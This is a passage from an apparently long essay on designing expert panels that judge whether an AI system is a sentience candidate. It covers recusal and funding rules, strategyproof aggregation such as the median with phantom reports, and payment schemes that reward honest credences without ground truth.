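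|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | None | 0.110 | 0.045 |
| Nobody with a grant for research on AI sentience | 0.02, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Nobody who has published a view on whether this system is sentient | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.30 | 0.127 | 0.080 |

The first rule removes mostly believers, because people who take AI sentience seriously are more likely to apply for such grants. The second removes mostly sceptics, because a published case against all digital sentience also covers this system. The panel would declare the system a sentience candidate under the second rule but not under the first, although both sound like ordinary safeguards, one against financial bias and the other against closed minds.

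A convener could check whether a proposed exclusion rule is lopsided by applying it to candidates whose views are known and counting how many it removes on each side. She should choose the rule before anyone runs the check, so that she isn't tempted to try several and keep the one whose panel she likes best. She should also publish the result. If the rule is lopsided, she could replace the excluded experts with others who hold similar views.

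### Balancing nominations or drawing lots

The convener could instead let opposing camps nominate equal numbers of members. This would prevent either camp from filling the panel, and there is good evidence that who sits on a panel affects its conclusions. The Institute of Medicine cites a review which found that doctors who performed a procedure were more likely than others to judge it appropriate.

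Giving each camp the same number of seats can still bias a panel. Suppose four-fifths of the field have a credence of 0.02 that a system is sentient and the rest have 0.40. The field's mean is 0.096, but a panel with five members from each camp would have a mean of 0.21. An even split would also encourage each camp to nominate its firmest supporters, as national federations did with figure-skating judges. People who belonged to neither camp might have no one to nominate them.

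Drawing members by lot from a pool of qualified experts avoids both problems, and no developer or campaigner can influence the draw. But the result can depend on who is drawn, even when the members are honest and the evidence is the same. If the convener drew five people from the ten in the example above, 149 of the 252 possible panels would have a mean of at least 0.10, so the system would have a 59% chance of becoming a sentience candidate.

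With a pool of only ten experts, the convener would do better to ask all of them for their credences. Drawing lots makes more sense when the pool is large, or when the panel needs a small group to study confidential records. Either way, someone has to decide who is qualified, and that decision can bias the pool as much as a recusal rule can.

### Employees as technical witnesses

A developer's engineers could explain their system to the panel without joining it. They would answer questions and hand over records, then leave before the members discussed the evidence. The World Health Organization divided roles in a related way for a guideline on avian influenza, with methodologists without conflicts chairing the panel and preparing the evidence summaries.

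Letting a developer's engineers testify but not vote keeps their knowledge available to the panel, but it also leaves them much of their influence, possibly more than it removes. A member whose credence is already low can barely lower the panel's mean by misreporting it, whereas a developer that withholds test results can lower every member's credence.

Each meeting of the drug committees has a session in which members of the public can testify, and companies sometimes pay for speakers' travel. Gentilini and colleagues found that speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to give favourable testimony, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Many of these speakers may be patients whom the drug has helped, so the payment need not explain their support. Still, the association is much more consistent than the one between financial conflicts and committee members' votes.

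A sentience panel could reduce the risk by sending the developer written questions and asking for the underlying records as well as a summary. An outside specialist with access to the same system could then repeat the most important tests. The witness should say when she doesn't know an answer, and the panel should publish the questions she declined to answer. A false statement about training data is also easier to expose than a false credence, because the company's records could disprove it.

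### Who appoints, who pays and who may publish

Careful recusal rules won't help much if a developer chooses the convener. Under the Institute of Medicine's standards, people with conflicts should not lead a guideline panel, and funders should not help develop the guideline. A sentience panel would need at least the same separation. A body with no stake in the verdict could appoint the members for fixed terms, so that a developer couldn't have someone removed after an unwelcome report.

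The panel also needs to publish its rules for recusal and waivers. According to GAO, the FDA withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders can't check whether the FDA treats similar members alike. On a sentience panel, where most of the useful members would need a waiver, unpublished rules would let the convener admit the experts she agreed with and recuse the others.

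Funding can reach members indirectly. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA drug committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organisation that received money from drug companies, and at 11%, the organisation had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these ties affected votes, but a rule requiring members to disclose only personal income would have missed them. A sentience panel should ask who funds a member's employer or campaign group, including foundations with an interest in the field.

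Outside evaluators of AI systems can have conflicts of interest too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it took no payment from OpenAI for its 2026 report on an incident involving the company's agents. Refusing a fee removes an obvious reason to be lenient, but an unpaid evaluator may still need the company's goodwill to get access to its records, staff and unreleased models. Eleos AI needs similar cooperation from Anthropic to review its Claude models.

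A government could deal with both problems by law, requiring developers to give the panel access and charging all large developers a fixed levy to fund the panel. No company could then withdraw its share after a verdict it disliked. The levy shouldn't depend on how many systems the panel declares sentience candidates, or the panel would have a financial reason to find more of them. Foundations could fund the panel instead, but some also fund one side of the debate. A government that hopes its own AI industry will succeed isn't a neutral funder either. Mixing the sources would at least let the panel survive losing any one of them.

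Without such a law, the panel has to negotiate access, and the most important term is the right to publish. A developer has good reasons to see a draft, since it may contain trade secrets or factual errors. The agreement could give the developer two weeks to point these out but no power to delay the report or change its conclusions. If the developer insists on removing a passage, the panel should mark the gap and give the reason. It should also list the records and tests it asked for and didn't get.

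## Ways of combining credences that limit manipulation

Even a carefully chosen panel will include people who want a particular verdict, so the convener needs a rule for combining credences that gives them little to gain from a false report. If the convener takes the mean, one member of the nine-expert panel could raise the aggregate from 0.082 to above a threshold of 0.10. When members' preferences have a simple shape, some other rules give no member a reason to exaggerate, and economists know exactly which rules these are.

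### Preferences with a single peak

A member has single-peaked preferences if she likes one aggregate best and, on each side of it, prefers closer aggregates to more distant ones. Omar, whose preferred aggregate is 0.15, would rather see 0.12 than 0.08, and 0.20 than 0.30. The definition allows him to prefer either 0.12 or 0.20 to the other, because they lie on opposite sides of 0.15.

Most of the interests that could bias a sentience panel fit this description. An advocate may want the aggregate as high as possible, so her peak is at 1. A developer that wants to look conscientious without having to take precautions has a peak just below the action threshold.

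### Why nobody can improve on the median

Suppose an odd number of members each report their preferred aggregate, and the panel adopts the median. No member can then bring the result closer to her preference by misreporting. Hannah prefers 0.25 and would like the median, 0.05, to rise. If she reports 0.6 or 1 instead, she is still above the median, so it doesn't change. If she reports something below the median, it either stays the same or falls, and a fall is worse for her. The reverse holds for Lucy, who is below the median, and a member whose report is the median already has what she wants.

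This holds whatever the other members report, so nobody needs to guess what her colleagues will do. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) gives the same argument for people choosing a shared office temperature. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) traces the result to the economist Duncan Black, who showed in 1948 that the median is also the option that majority voting selects.

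The median also avoids the log-odds pool's sensitivity to extra decimal places in very low credences. The panel's figure is the same whether Lucy reports 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.

On a panel with an even number of members, the usual median, halfway between the middle two reports, is not strategyproof. If four members prefer 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, the midpoint is 0.07. The third member can raise it to exactly 0.10 by reporting 0.16. The convener could prevent this by always using the lower of the two middle reports, by always using the higher, or by adding a fifth report of her own, fixed in advance.

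### Moulin's theorem and phantom reports

Fixed reports turn out to be the key to the whole subject. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask each person only for a preferred result and treat everyone alike. He showed that if such a rule is strategyproof and efficient, it must take the median of the members' reports and some fixed ones. Efficient here means that the result never falls outside the range of the members' preferred values. Later writers call the fixed reports phantoms. With $n$ members there are $n-1$ of them:

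$$A=\text{median}(r_1,\ldots,r_n,\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_{n-1})$$

The convener chooses the phantoms $\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_{n-1}$ before anyone reports. The argument for the plain median still applies with phantoms included, because each phantom acts as a report that never changes. The theorem also establishes the converse, that no other rule of this kind is strategyproof. That excludes the mean, the log-odds pool and every trimmed mean that still averages two or more reports.

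The positions of the phantoms determine how cautious the panel is. On a panel of nine, four phantoms at 0 and four at 1 cancel out and leave the plain median. Moving some from 0 to 1 makes it easier for a worried minority to trigger precautions:

| Phantoms at 0 | Phantoms at 1 | The aggregate is | Result if all nine are honest | Reports of 0.10 or more needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
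| 6 | 2 | The seventh-highest report | 0.03 | Seven |
| 4 | 4 | The median | 0.05 | Five |
| 2 | 6 | The third-highest report | 0.10 | Three |
| 0 | 8 | The highest report | 0.25 | One |

A convener who thinks three worried experts out of nine are enough to justify precautions can openly choose the third row, but then three partisans could also trigger those precautions.

The convener can also place phantoms between 0 and 1. If they are evenly spaced at 1/9, 2/9, ..., 8/9, the aggregate is the largest figure $y$ for which at least a share $y$ of the members report $y$ or more. On the nine-expert panel, the aggregate is 0.15, because two of the nine members (22%) report 0.15 or more and only one (11%) reports a higher figure.

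This is the same figure the panel reached when it used the mean and every member exaggerated. The two match because strategic voting under the mean always leads to the median of the members' preferred values and these evenly spaced phantoms, as Louis and colleagues show. A convener who is happy with that outcome can therefore get it without anyone misstating a preference.

If the convener gives up efficiency, Moulin's theorem allows $n+1$ phantoms, and the lowest and highest set a floor and a ceiling on the panel's credence. If a panel of nine has ten phantoms and the lowest is 0.01, the panel can never report less than 0.01. That would guard against overconfidence shared by a whole field, but the panel would report 0.01 even if all nine members sincerely thought 0.001 was right.

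### When preferences have more than one peak

Suppose Nadia, a member of another nine-person panel, wants precautions and would most like an aggregate of 0.12. Her preferences have two peaks, because if the aggregate stays below the panel's threshold of 0.10, she prefers 0.02 to 0.07. A developer could use 0.07 to advertise its concern while changing nothing.

Four of Nadia's colleagues report 0.02 or slightly less, and the other four report 0.07 or more, with one at exactly 0.07. If Nadia reports 0.12, the median is 0.07, the result she likes least. If she reports 0, the median is 0.02, so she has a reason to report the opposite of what she wants.

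No better-designed rule would solve this problem in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that when there are at least three possible results and people may rank them in any order, every strategyproof rule that can produce all the results is a dictatorship, meaning that it always follows the same person's ranking, whatever the others report. Moulin's theorem allows other strategyproof rules only because it excludes preferences like Nadia's.

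A panel with only two possible results also avoids this problem. If Nadia's panel published only whether the system was a sentience candidate, she could do no better than report a figure above the threshold. But the panel's client would have no number to use for other decisions, such as choosing among several precautions.

### The median and the trimmed mean under attack

The nine experts' credences are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Their median is 0.05, and it stays there if Hannah reports 1. Three experts are already at or above the threshold of 0.10, so the median would reach it only if two of the other six also reported at least 0.10.

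A trimmed mean that drops one report from each end gives 0.069. It stops Hannah completely, since the panel discards her report whether she writes 0.25 or 1. It doesn't stop the others. The member at 0.10 can raise the result to 0.09 by reporting 1, because the panel then discards her report and has to count Hannah's 0.25 instead. The table shows what happens when one member reports 1 and the rest are honest:

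| Who reports 1 | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Hannah (0.25) | 0.05 | 0.069 |
| Omar (0.15) | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| The member at 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.090 |
| The member at 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.093 |
| Either member at 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.097 |
| The member at 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| The member at 0.02, or Lucy (0.01) | 0.08 | 0.101 |

Any one of the three members with the lowest credences could single-handedly raise the trimmed mean to the threshold, but none of the nine members could do the same with the median.

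Trimming looks worse still if everyone is strategic and wants the aggregate to match their own credence. Louis and colleagues worked out the result for every degree of trimming. They looked for outcomes that no group of members could change to the benefit of everyone in the group, since with trimming almost any figure can survive if people only consider changing their reports one at a time. As long as the panel averages more than one report, nearly everyone still reports 0 or 1, as under the mean. Their formula gives these results for the nine experts:

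| Reports dropped from each end | Everyone honest | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|
| None (the mean) | 0.082 | 0.150 |
| One | 0.069 | 0.143 |
| Two | 0.062 | 0.100 |
| Three | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| Four (the median) | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Even if a convener dropped the two highest and two lowest reports to counter exaggeration, strategic members could still bring the panel exactly to its threshold.

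Louis and colleagues also tested three of these rules in a laboratory, with groups of five people. Participants misreported about as much under a trimmed mean, which dropped the highest and lowest reports, as under the ordinary mean, although those with extreme ideals were slightly more sincere under the trimmed mean. People were more sincere still under the median. As the theory predicts, more trimming moved the result towards the median participant's ideal.

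The case for trimming is stronger when only a few members are dishonest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, assume that at most $k$ experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone's reports and can work together. The other experts are equally reliable, and each honestly reports a high or low signal. Guo and Kong looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss compared with an ideal judge who knows how the honest experts' evidence fits together. If loss is measured by absolute error, the best rule is to drop the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest reports and average the rest, as long as adversaries are a small enough share of the panel.

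This result depends heavily on its assumptions. A different rule is best if the penalty is the square of the error. When Guo and Kong allowed a wider range of reports and evidence, they found that a small group of adversaries could attack the aggregate effectively. Sentience panels are closer to this case because their members report probabilities and start from rival theories. Trimming could still be reasonable if the convener correctly believes that only one or two members have a serious stake.

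Libor, a benchmark interest rate used in many financial contracts, was a trimmed mean of the borrowing costs that large banks reported. Investigators found that some banks had manipulated their figures. In *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017) found that other ways of calculating the rate could significantly reduce the effect of manipulation. A conference abstract of their work, *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, reports that using a larger panel or the median substantially reduced the influence of individual banks. The abstract covers manipulation attempts by up to three banks at once.

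The finding about the median should apply fairly well to sentience panels, because it concerns how far a false figure can move a result, whatever the figure measures. But the incentives differ, because a bank with large contracts can profit from a tiny movement in a rate, whereas a small movement in a panel's aggregate may not matter unless it pushes the aggregate across the threshold. Enlarging the panel would also be difficult, because there are so few experts to choose from.

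### A preferred aggregate is not a belief

Under Moulin's theorem, members have no reason to report anything except their preferred aggregate, so they may still misreport their credences under a "strategyproof" rule. The member with a credence of 0.03 may want precautions because she thinks neglecting a sentient system would be terrible. If her preferred aggregate is 1, she can raise the median from 0.05 to 0.08 by reporting 1, which counts as honest under the theorem.

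Write $r$ for a member's report, $c$ for her credence and $q$ for her preferred aggregate. Her misreporting has two parts:

$$r-c=(r-q)+(q-c)$$

A strategyproof rule removes a panel member's reason to exaggerate tactically, as she would under the mean. It does not remove the difference between her credence $c$ and the credence $q$ she wants the panel to announce. If she wants the panel to adopt her own credence, $q$ equals $c$ and honest reporting is her best policy, but this is much more likely to be true of a sincere theorist than of a developer's consultant.

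The theorem also gives no guarantee for a member who treats her colleagues' credences as evidence, because the aggregate she prefers then depends on what they know.

The median limits the harm false reports can do. As long as no more than four of the nine members misreport, the median can't go above the highest credence among the honest members or below the lowest. Under the mean, one member can push the result above every honest credence on the panel.

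But the range of honest credences can be wide. If four of the five members with the lowest credences reported 1, the median would rise to Hannah's 0.25, and two of them doing so would be enough to reach the threshold. If five members report falsely, they can move the median outside the honest range, to any figure they like. The median therefore gives little protection on a panel appointed mainly by developers or mainly by advocates.

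### Reporting grades of evidence

Birch's sentience-candidate standard depends on how much evidence of sentience there is, and a single credence is poorly suited to expressing that. A panel could instead define grades of evidence, such as negligible, weak, moderate and strong, and ask each member how likely each grade is to be correct.

Laraki and Varloot extend Moulin's theorem to reports of this kind. For each grade $a$, the panel first adds up the probability that a member gives to that grade and everything below it. Call this total $P_i(a)$ for member $i$. The simplest version of their method takes the median of these totals, grade by grade:

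$$P(a)=\text{median}\big(P_1(a),\ldots,P_n(a)\big)$$

The panel then subtracts each total from the next to recover the probability of each grade. In the following invented example, the last three rows show different ways of combining three members' reports:

| | Negligible | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Rosa | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Yusuf | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
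| Mean | 40% | 27% | 22% | 12% |
| Median of the totals | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Median with evenly spaced phantoms | 40% | 27% | 3% | 30% |

For example, the members' totals for "weak or lower" are 90%, 80% and 30%, with a median of 80%. The panel's probability of at least moderate evidence is therefore 20%.

Under the mean, Yusuf could raise the panel's probability of strong evidence from 12% to his own 30% by reporting 85%. Under the median of the totals, he couldn't raise it above 5% whatever he reported. Laraki and Varloot prove that this protection holds whichever grade the panel draws its line at. No member can bring the panel's probability that the evidence falls on one side of the line closer to the value she wants by reporting a different value. Members don't need to know in advance where the line will be.

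In this example the median reproduces Rosa's report, because hers lies between the other two at every grade. Laraki and Varloot consider this lack of diversity a drawback and prefer to add evenly spaced phantoms, here at 1/3 and 2/3. That version gives strong evidence a probability of 30%, so the result still reflects Yusuf's concern. Oddly, it gives moderate evidence only 3%, although every member gave it at least 10%. In other cases it can give zero probability to a grade that every member thinks possible.

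If the panel had decided to recommend precautions when the probability of at least moderate evidence reached 25%, the median with phantoms (33%) would trigger the recommendation but the plain median (20%) would not.

The method's protection also depends on what members care about. It protects against a member who wants the panel's totals to be close to her own, but another member might judge the result by the probability of each grade separately, ignoring the grades' order. Laraki and Varloot show that with four or more grades, no rule protects against both kinds of member unless it is a dictatorship or sometimes contradicts a certainty that all members share. A member who wants precautions can also still report a distribution she doesn't believe.

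### What the median costs

The median resists a few extreme reports because it ignores how extreme they are, so it treats well-informed experts the same way as partisans. Suppose Hannah and Omar have studied the developer's training records, which their colleagues haven't seen, and both have a credence of 0.90. The panel's mean rises to 0.24, but its median is still 0.05. A convener looking only at the reports couldn't tell whether the two had found something important or were trying to sway the result.

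The obvious remedy is for Hannah and Omar to show the others what they found before anyone reports. If the evidence is confidential, the panel could instead give their two reports more weight. Laraki and Varloot's methods allow for weights, and counting each report three times would raise the median to 0.10. But Hannah and Omar would then have six of the thirteen votes, and someone would have to decide beforehand that they deserved the extra weight.

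The median also loses some accuracy when everyone is honest. Caragiannis and colleagues compare rules by how well they estimate the average opinion of a large population from a sample. If opinions follow a bell curve, the median's expected squared error is about $\pi/2$ (1.57) times the mean's. A large panel using the median would therefore need about 57% more members to be as accurate as one using the mean.

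The loss can be much greater if opinions are lopsided. If slightly more than half of a large field has a credence of 0 and everyone else has a credence of 1, the average is almost 0.5, but the median is 0. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the median's squared error can reach 1/4 (an error of 0.5) in such cases, whereas the best strategyproof rules keep it to 1/16 (an error of 0.25), even with very large samples. The limits that Renault and Trannoy derived for strategic averaging imply that evenly spaced phantoms achieve this.

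A rule with a better worst case can still do worse on a particular panel. On the nine-expert panel, the honest mean is 0.082. The plain median misses it by 0.032, and the median with evenly spaced phantoms misses it by 0.068. Most experts on a panel about a current chatbot might well have low credences, and the plain median would then probably be closer. These comparisons also assume that the average opinion is the right target, and they don't test whether the experts are right about the system.

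All of these rules lose some information. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, point out that two weak signs of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose two experts start with a credence of 0.01, and each finds independent evidence that is five times as likely if the system is sentient as if it is not. Each then has a credence of about 0.05, and the mean, the median and the log-odds pool all give that same figure. Someone who knew about both findings would multiply the starting odds by 25 and arrive at 0.20.

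Even when all the experts are honest, their credences alone may not be enough to produce an accurate forecast. Arieli and colleagues studied large groups of experts who share a starting probability that the person combining their forecasts doesn't know. In the worst case, that person can do hardly any better than ignore the forecasts and say 0.5. So whether panel members have pooled their evidence may matter more than the accuracy a convener gives up by choosing the median. Members of a sentience panel will often have seen the same test results, which reduces the problem of members having different evidence but doesn't remove it.

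The plain median is probably the best default for a small panel on which several members have conflicts of interest. A convener who wants more caution can instead use a higher reported credence, such as the third-highest of nine, and explain why. She should publish every member's credence along with the aggregate, so that readers can see a worried minority even when the median doesn't reflect it.

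### Announcing the threshold in advance

A panel of nine that uses the median declares a system a sentience candidate if at least five members report a credence at or above the threshold. Once members know the threshold, each report works as a vote for or against precautions, and its distance from the threshold does not affect the verdict.

This makes a false report harder to notice. Suppose the panel has announced a threshold of 0.10. The member with a credence of 0.08 and one of the members at 0.05 want precautions, so both write 0.10. The median rises to 0.10 and the panel declares the system a sentience candidate. Neither member reports an extreme figure, and both could easily persuade themselves that 0.10 is within their range of uncertainty.

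If members who report strategically didn't know the threshold, they would have to report higher figures to be confident of passing it, and these might look suspicious. But a secret threshold lets the convener choose the verdict after reading the reports. It also prevents members from objecting openly to a threshold they think is too high.

The convener could set the threshold before the panel meets and give it to an outside auditor in a sealed document. Members would report their first credences, and the auditor would then reveal the threshold. Members could revise their credences, but they would have to give reasons, and the panel would publish both sets. If several credences moved from just below the threshold to just above it without new evidence, readers would have good reason to doubt the verdict.

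## Rewarding and checking credences that can never be verified

Using the median limits how far a false credence can move a panel's result, but it gives a member who wants precautions no reason to report what she believes. Proper scoring rules reward honesty in forecasting tournaments, where the organisers can compare each forecast with what happened, but panels on AI sentience may never learn the right answer. Economists and computer scientists have invented payment methods that work without a known outcome, and a panel can also check its members' credences without paying for them.

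### Why the quadratic rule rewards honesty

The quadratic rule is one of the best-known proper scoring rules. Suppose an expert reports a credence $r$ that something is true. Let $x$ be 1 if it turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't, and let $M$ be the prize scale, the most she can earn. She receives

$$M\left[1-(x-r)^2\right]$$

If her real credence is $c$, her expected payment is

$$M\left[1-c(1-r)^2-(1-c)r^2\right]=M\left[1-c(1-c)-(r-c)^2\right]$$

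Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when $r=c$. Any other report costs her $M(r-c)^2$ on average. This assumes she cares about her average payment and doesn't mind risk.

Hannah, who has a credence of 0.25, has to report 0.41 to bring the mean of the nine-expert panel to its threshold of 0.10. That costs her 0.16² = 0.0256 times the prize scale. If the verdict is worth $V$ to her, she will be honest only if

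$$0.0256M\ge V,\qquad\text{or}\qquad M\ge 39V$$

If a verdict is worth $10,000 to her, the prize scale would have to be about $390,000. The other eight members would need the same scale, because each of them also has to add 0.16. The panel could subtract a fixed sum from everyone's payment without changing their incentives, but some members might then owe it money.

Under the quadratic rule, smaller lies are even harder to deter, and they are also the hardest to notice. Suppose the panel uses the median, and the deciding member has a credence of 0.08. She needs to overstate it by only 0.02, which lowers her expected prize by 0.0004 times the prize scale, so the scale must be 2,500$V$ to keep her honest.

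These sums also assume that the question will be settled. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a scoring rule still works if there is only a chance of checking the answer. But if Hannah thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will settle the question in time to pay her, the scale has to be a hundred times larger, or about 3,900$V$, and if she thinks there is no chance, no prize is large enough.

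The quadratic rule therefore fails on a sentience panel because nobody may ever learn the truth and because the members care about the verdict as well as their pay.

### Boutilier's compensation rule

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a way to handle the members' stake in the verdict. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the town park unless the forecast probability of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so would like to exaggerate the risk of rain.

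Under Boutilier's rule, the mayor pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score $S$ and deducts whatever her decision is worth to him. Write $d(r)$ for the decision that follows his report and $B$ for its value to him. His payment is

$$C(r,x)=S(r,x)-B\big(d(r),x\big)$$

He receives $C = S - B$ from the mayor and $B$ from the decision, for a total of $S$, which he maximises by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment rule under which such an expert does best by being honest has this form.

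Suppose the truth about the system will come out, the prize scale is $100,000 and the verdict is worth $10,000 to Hannah:

| | She reports 0.25 | She reports 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | $81,250 | $78,690 |
| Value of the verdict to her | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total without a deduction | $81,250 | $88,690 |
| Boutilier's deduction | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total with the deduction | $81,250 | $78,690 |

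Without the deduction she gains $7,440 by lying, and with it she loses $2,560. For this to work, the panel only has to promise to deduct the value of whatever decision it makes. It doesn't have to announce its threshold.

However, the panel needs to know what the verdict is worth to each member. If it estimates $8,000 for Hannah when the real figure is $10,000, she still has a $2,000 incentive to lie, and the prize scale must be about $78,000 to outweigh it. Boutilier shows more generally that a small error in the estimate leaves only a small incentive to lie. A panel might roughly estimate this value for a consultant who hopes to renew a contract, but not for an advocate who believes millions of suffering minds are at stake. Both would also have a reason to understate the value, since the panel will deduct it.

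A member who expects a large deduction may refuse to serve. To be sure of keeping her, the panel may have to offer as much as the difference between what her best and worst verdicts are worth to her. Boutilier concludes that a decision maker who cannot compel experts to take part should look for ones whose interests match its own or are small by comparison. His rule would also pay a developer's consultant more when the verdict went against her client, which the public might find hard to accept.

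Even a panel that could do all this couldn't calculate the score $S$ without knowing whether the system was sentient.

### Peer prediction

Other methods pay experts by comparing their answers with one another. Unlike Boutilier's rule, these methods don't need a known outcome. But as Lehmann notes, they generally assume that people don't care what anyone does with their answers, an assumption Boutilier's rule doesn't need.

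*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed one such method, peer prediction, for product reviews and academic refereeing. Each person says what she observed. The organiser uses her answer to calculate the probability of each answer another person might give, then uses a proper scoring rule to pay her according to how well those probabilities predicted that person's actual answer.

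Suppose a panel's members all start with a credence of 0.2 that a system is sentient, and each member's evidence points the right way 70% of the time. A member whose evidence favours sentience should expect a colleague's evidence to favour it with probability 0.45. If her evidence had favoured non-sentience, that probability would be 0.34.

If the panel paid for agreement, she would hide her evidence, because her colleague is still more likely to say "against". Under peer prediction, saying "for" commits her to a forecast of 0.45 that her colleague will say "for", which is what she believes, while saying "against" commits her to 0.34. With the quadratic rule, lying lowers her expected payment by about 0.012 times the prize scale. If her answer decided a verdict worth $V$ to her, the prize scale would have to be about 85$V$ to keep her honest.

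Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't the only one. In this example, all three of the following patterns are equilibria:

| What every member does | Average payment as a share of the prize scale |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.77 |
| Always says "for" | 0.69 |
| Always says "against" | 0.89 |

Members who agreed to say "against" regardless of what they had seen would earn more than honest members. If they also wanted to please the developer, the payments would reward them for doing so. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) adds that if everyone swaps the two answers, an organiser can't distinguish this from honest reporting without knowing beforehand how common each answer should be.

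The method also fails when members share a mistake, even if they have not coordinated their answers. If every member takes a chatbot's fluent talk about pain as evidence of sentience, their honest answers will match and they will all be well paid, although the evidence is worthless.

The standard version also requires the organiser to know the members' shared starting credence and how each piece of evidence should change it. A panel of rival theorists has no shared starting credence. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) examines methods in which the organiser asks a single question and knows little about people's beliefs, and finds that they can't give everyone a reason to be honest. Each member's evidence must also help to predict her colleague's answer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposal for eliciting honest grades that failed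 because it didn't meet this condition. It scored each grader against a figure unrelated to her own evidence, so giving the same grade every time scored at least as well as grading honestly.

According to Lehmann, Gao and colleagues ran the first experiment on peer prediction in 2014. Online workers played a simple version of the game over many rounds and soon coordinated on false answers that paid better. A control group that received a fixed fee was more honest. The experiment made coordination unusually easy, and telling the truth took no effort. Members of a sentience panel would have fewer rounds in which to learn, but many of them know one another and could coordinate by talking.

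*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a well-chosen scoring rule can make honesty pay better than any other equilibrium. Other later versions of peer prediction achieve something similar by asking each person many questions. Neither approach removes a panel member's stake in the verdict.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the starting credence. Each person picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the group will pick each answer. Answers score higher if they turn out to be more common than people predicted.

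The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks a system is a sentience candidate will usually expect more colleagues to share that view than a sceptic would expect. She should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common her opinion is.

Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of the group that gives answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it. In a simple version, a person who answers $k$ and predicts a share $y_j$ for each answer $j$ scores

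$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than the experts predicted, and the second rewards an accurate prediction. Suppose 30 of 100 experts say that a system is a sentience candidate, and everyone had predicted 20. The first term is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for those who said yes and ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 for those who said no. The second term subtracts 0.03 from everyone's score because the prediction was inaccurate.

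In the 2025 survey of digital minds, the AI specialists underestimated their own group's median credence. A Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, would therefore probably have rewarded the people with high credences.

This method is also open to collusion. If the 30 experts who said yes agree to predict a share of only 5%, their answer looks more surprising and their first term rises by 0.42. Their worse predictions lower their score by 0.30, leaving a net gain of 0.12. If all 100 experts instead agree to say no and to predict that everyone will, each scores 0, which is also the average for honest experts under this formula. Anyone who wanted a negative verdict could therefore help produce one without lowering the group's average score.

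The original version needs many more people than most sentience panels would have, but later versions work with two or three. It also assumes that people start with the same beliefs. Lehmann found no study that had checked this assumption for its own participants, and says public data from related studies often show very different starting beliefs.

Most tests haven't measured whether the formula itself makes people honest, because researchers usually tell participants that honesty will earn them the most without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity. People who actually had to donate gave 44%, while people answering hypothetically said 77%. A third group, who also answered hypothetically but were told that honesty would pay, said 47%.

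Experts may be harder to persuade that honesty pays best. In a study by Barrage and Lee, the same assurance made only women and inexperienced participants more honest. Members of a sentience panel could look up the method and find that honesty is guaranteed to pay best only if everyone else is honest and the method's other assumptions hold.

Some evidence supports the formula too. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants heard nothing about honesty but saw their scores after each question, and they gradually stopped claiming to recognise names that the researchers had made up. A sentience panel would struggle to reproduce this because its members answer one main question, so they can't learn from a long series of scores.

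### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organiser divides people into groups at random, takes the median of each group's answers and pays each group according to how close its median is to another group's. If everyone expects the other group's median to be close to the truth, the easiest way to match it is to try to find the right answer.

Suppose one group of five experts reports credences of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, with a median of 0.05, and another group has a median of 0.08. Under a quadratic rule, each group loses 0.03² = 0.0009 times the prize scale. The result would be the same if the expert who reported 0.30 had reported 0.05 instead. If she were paid individually for matching the other group's median and expected it to be 0.05, she would do best to report 0.05, even if she had seen important evidence that the other group hadn't.

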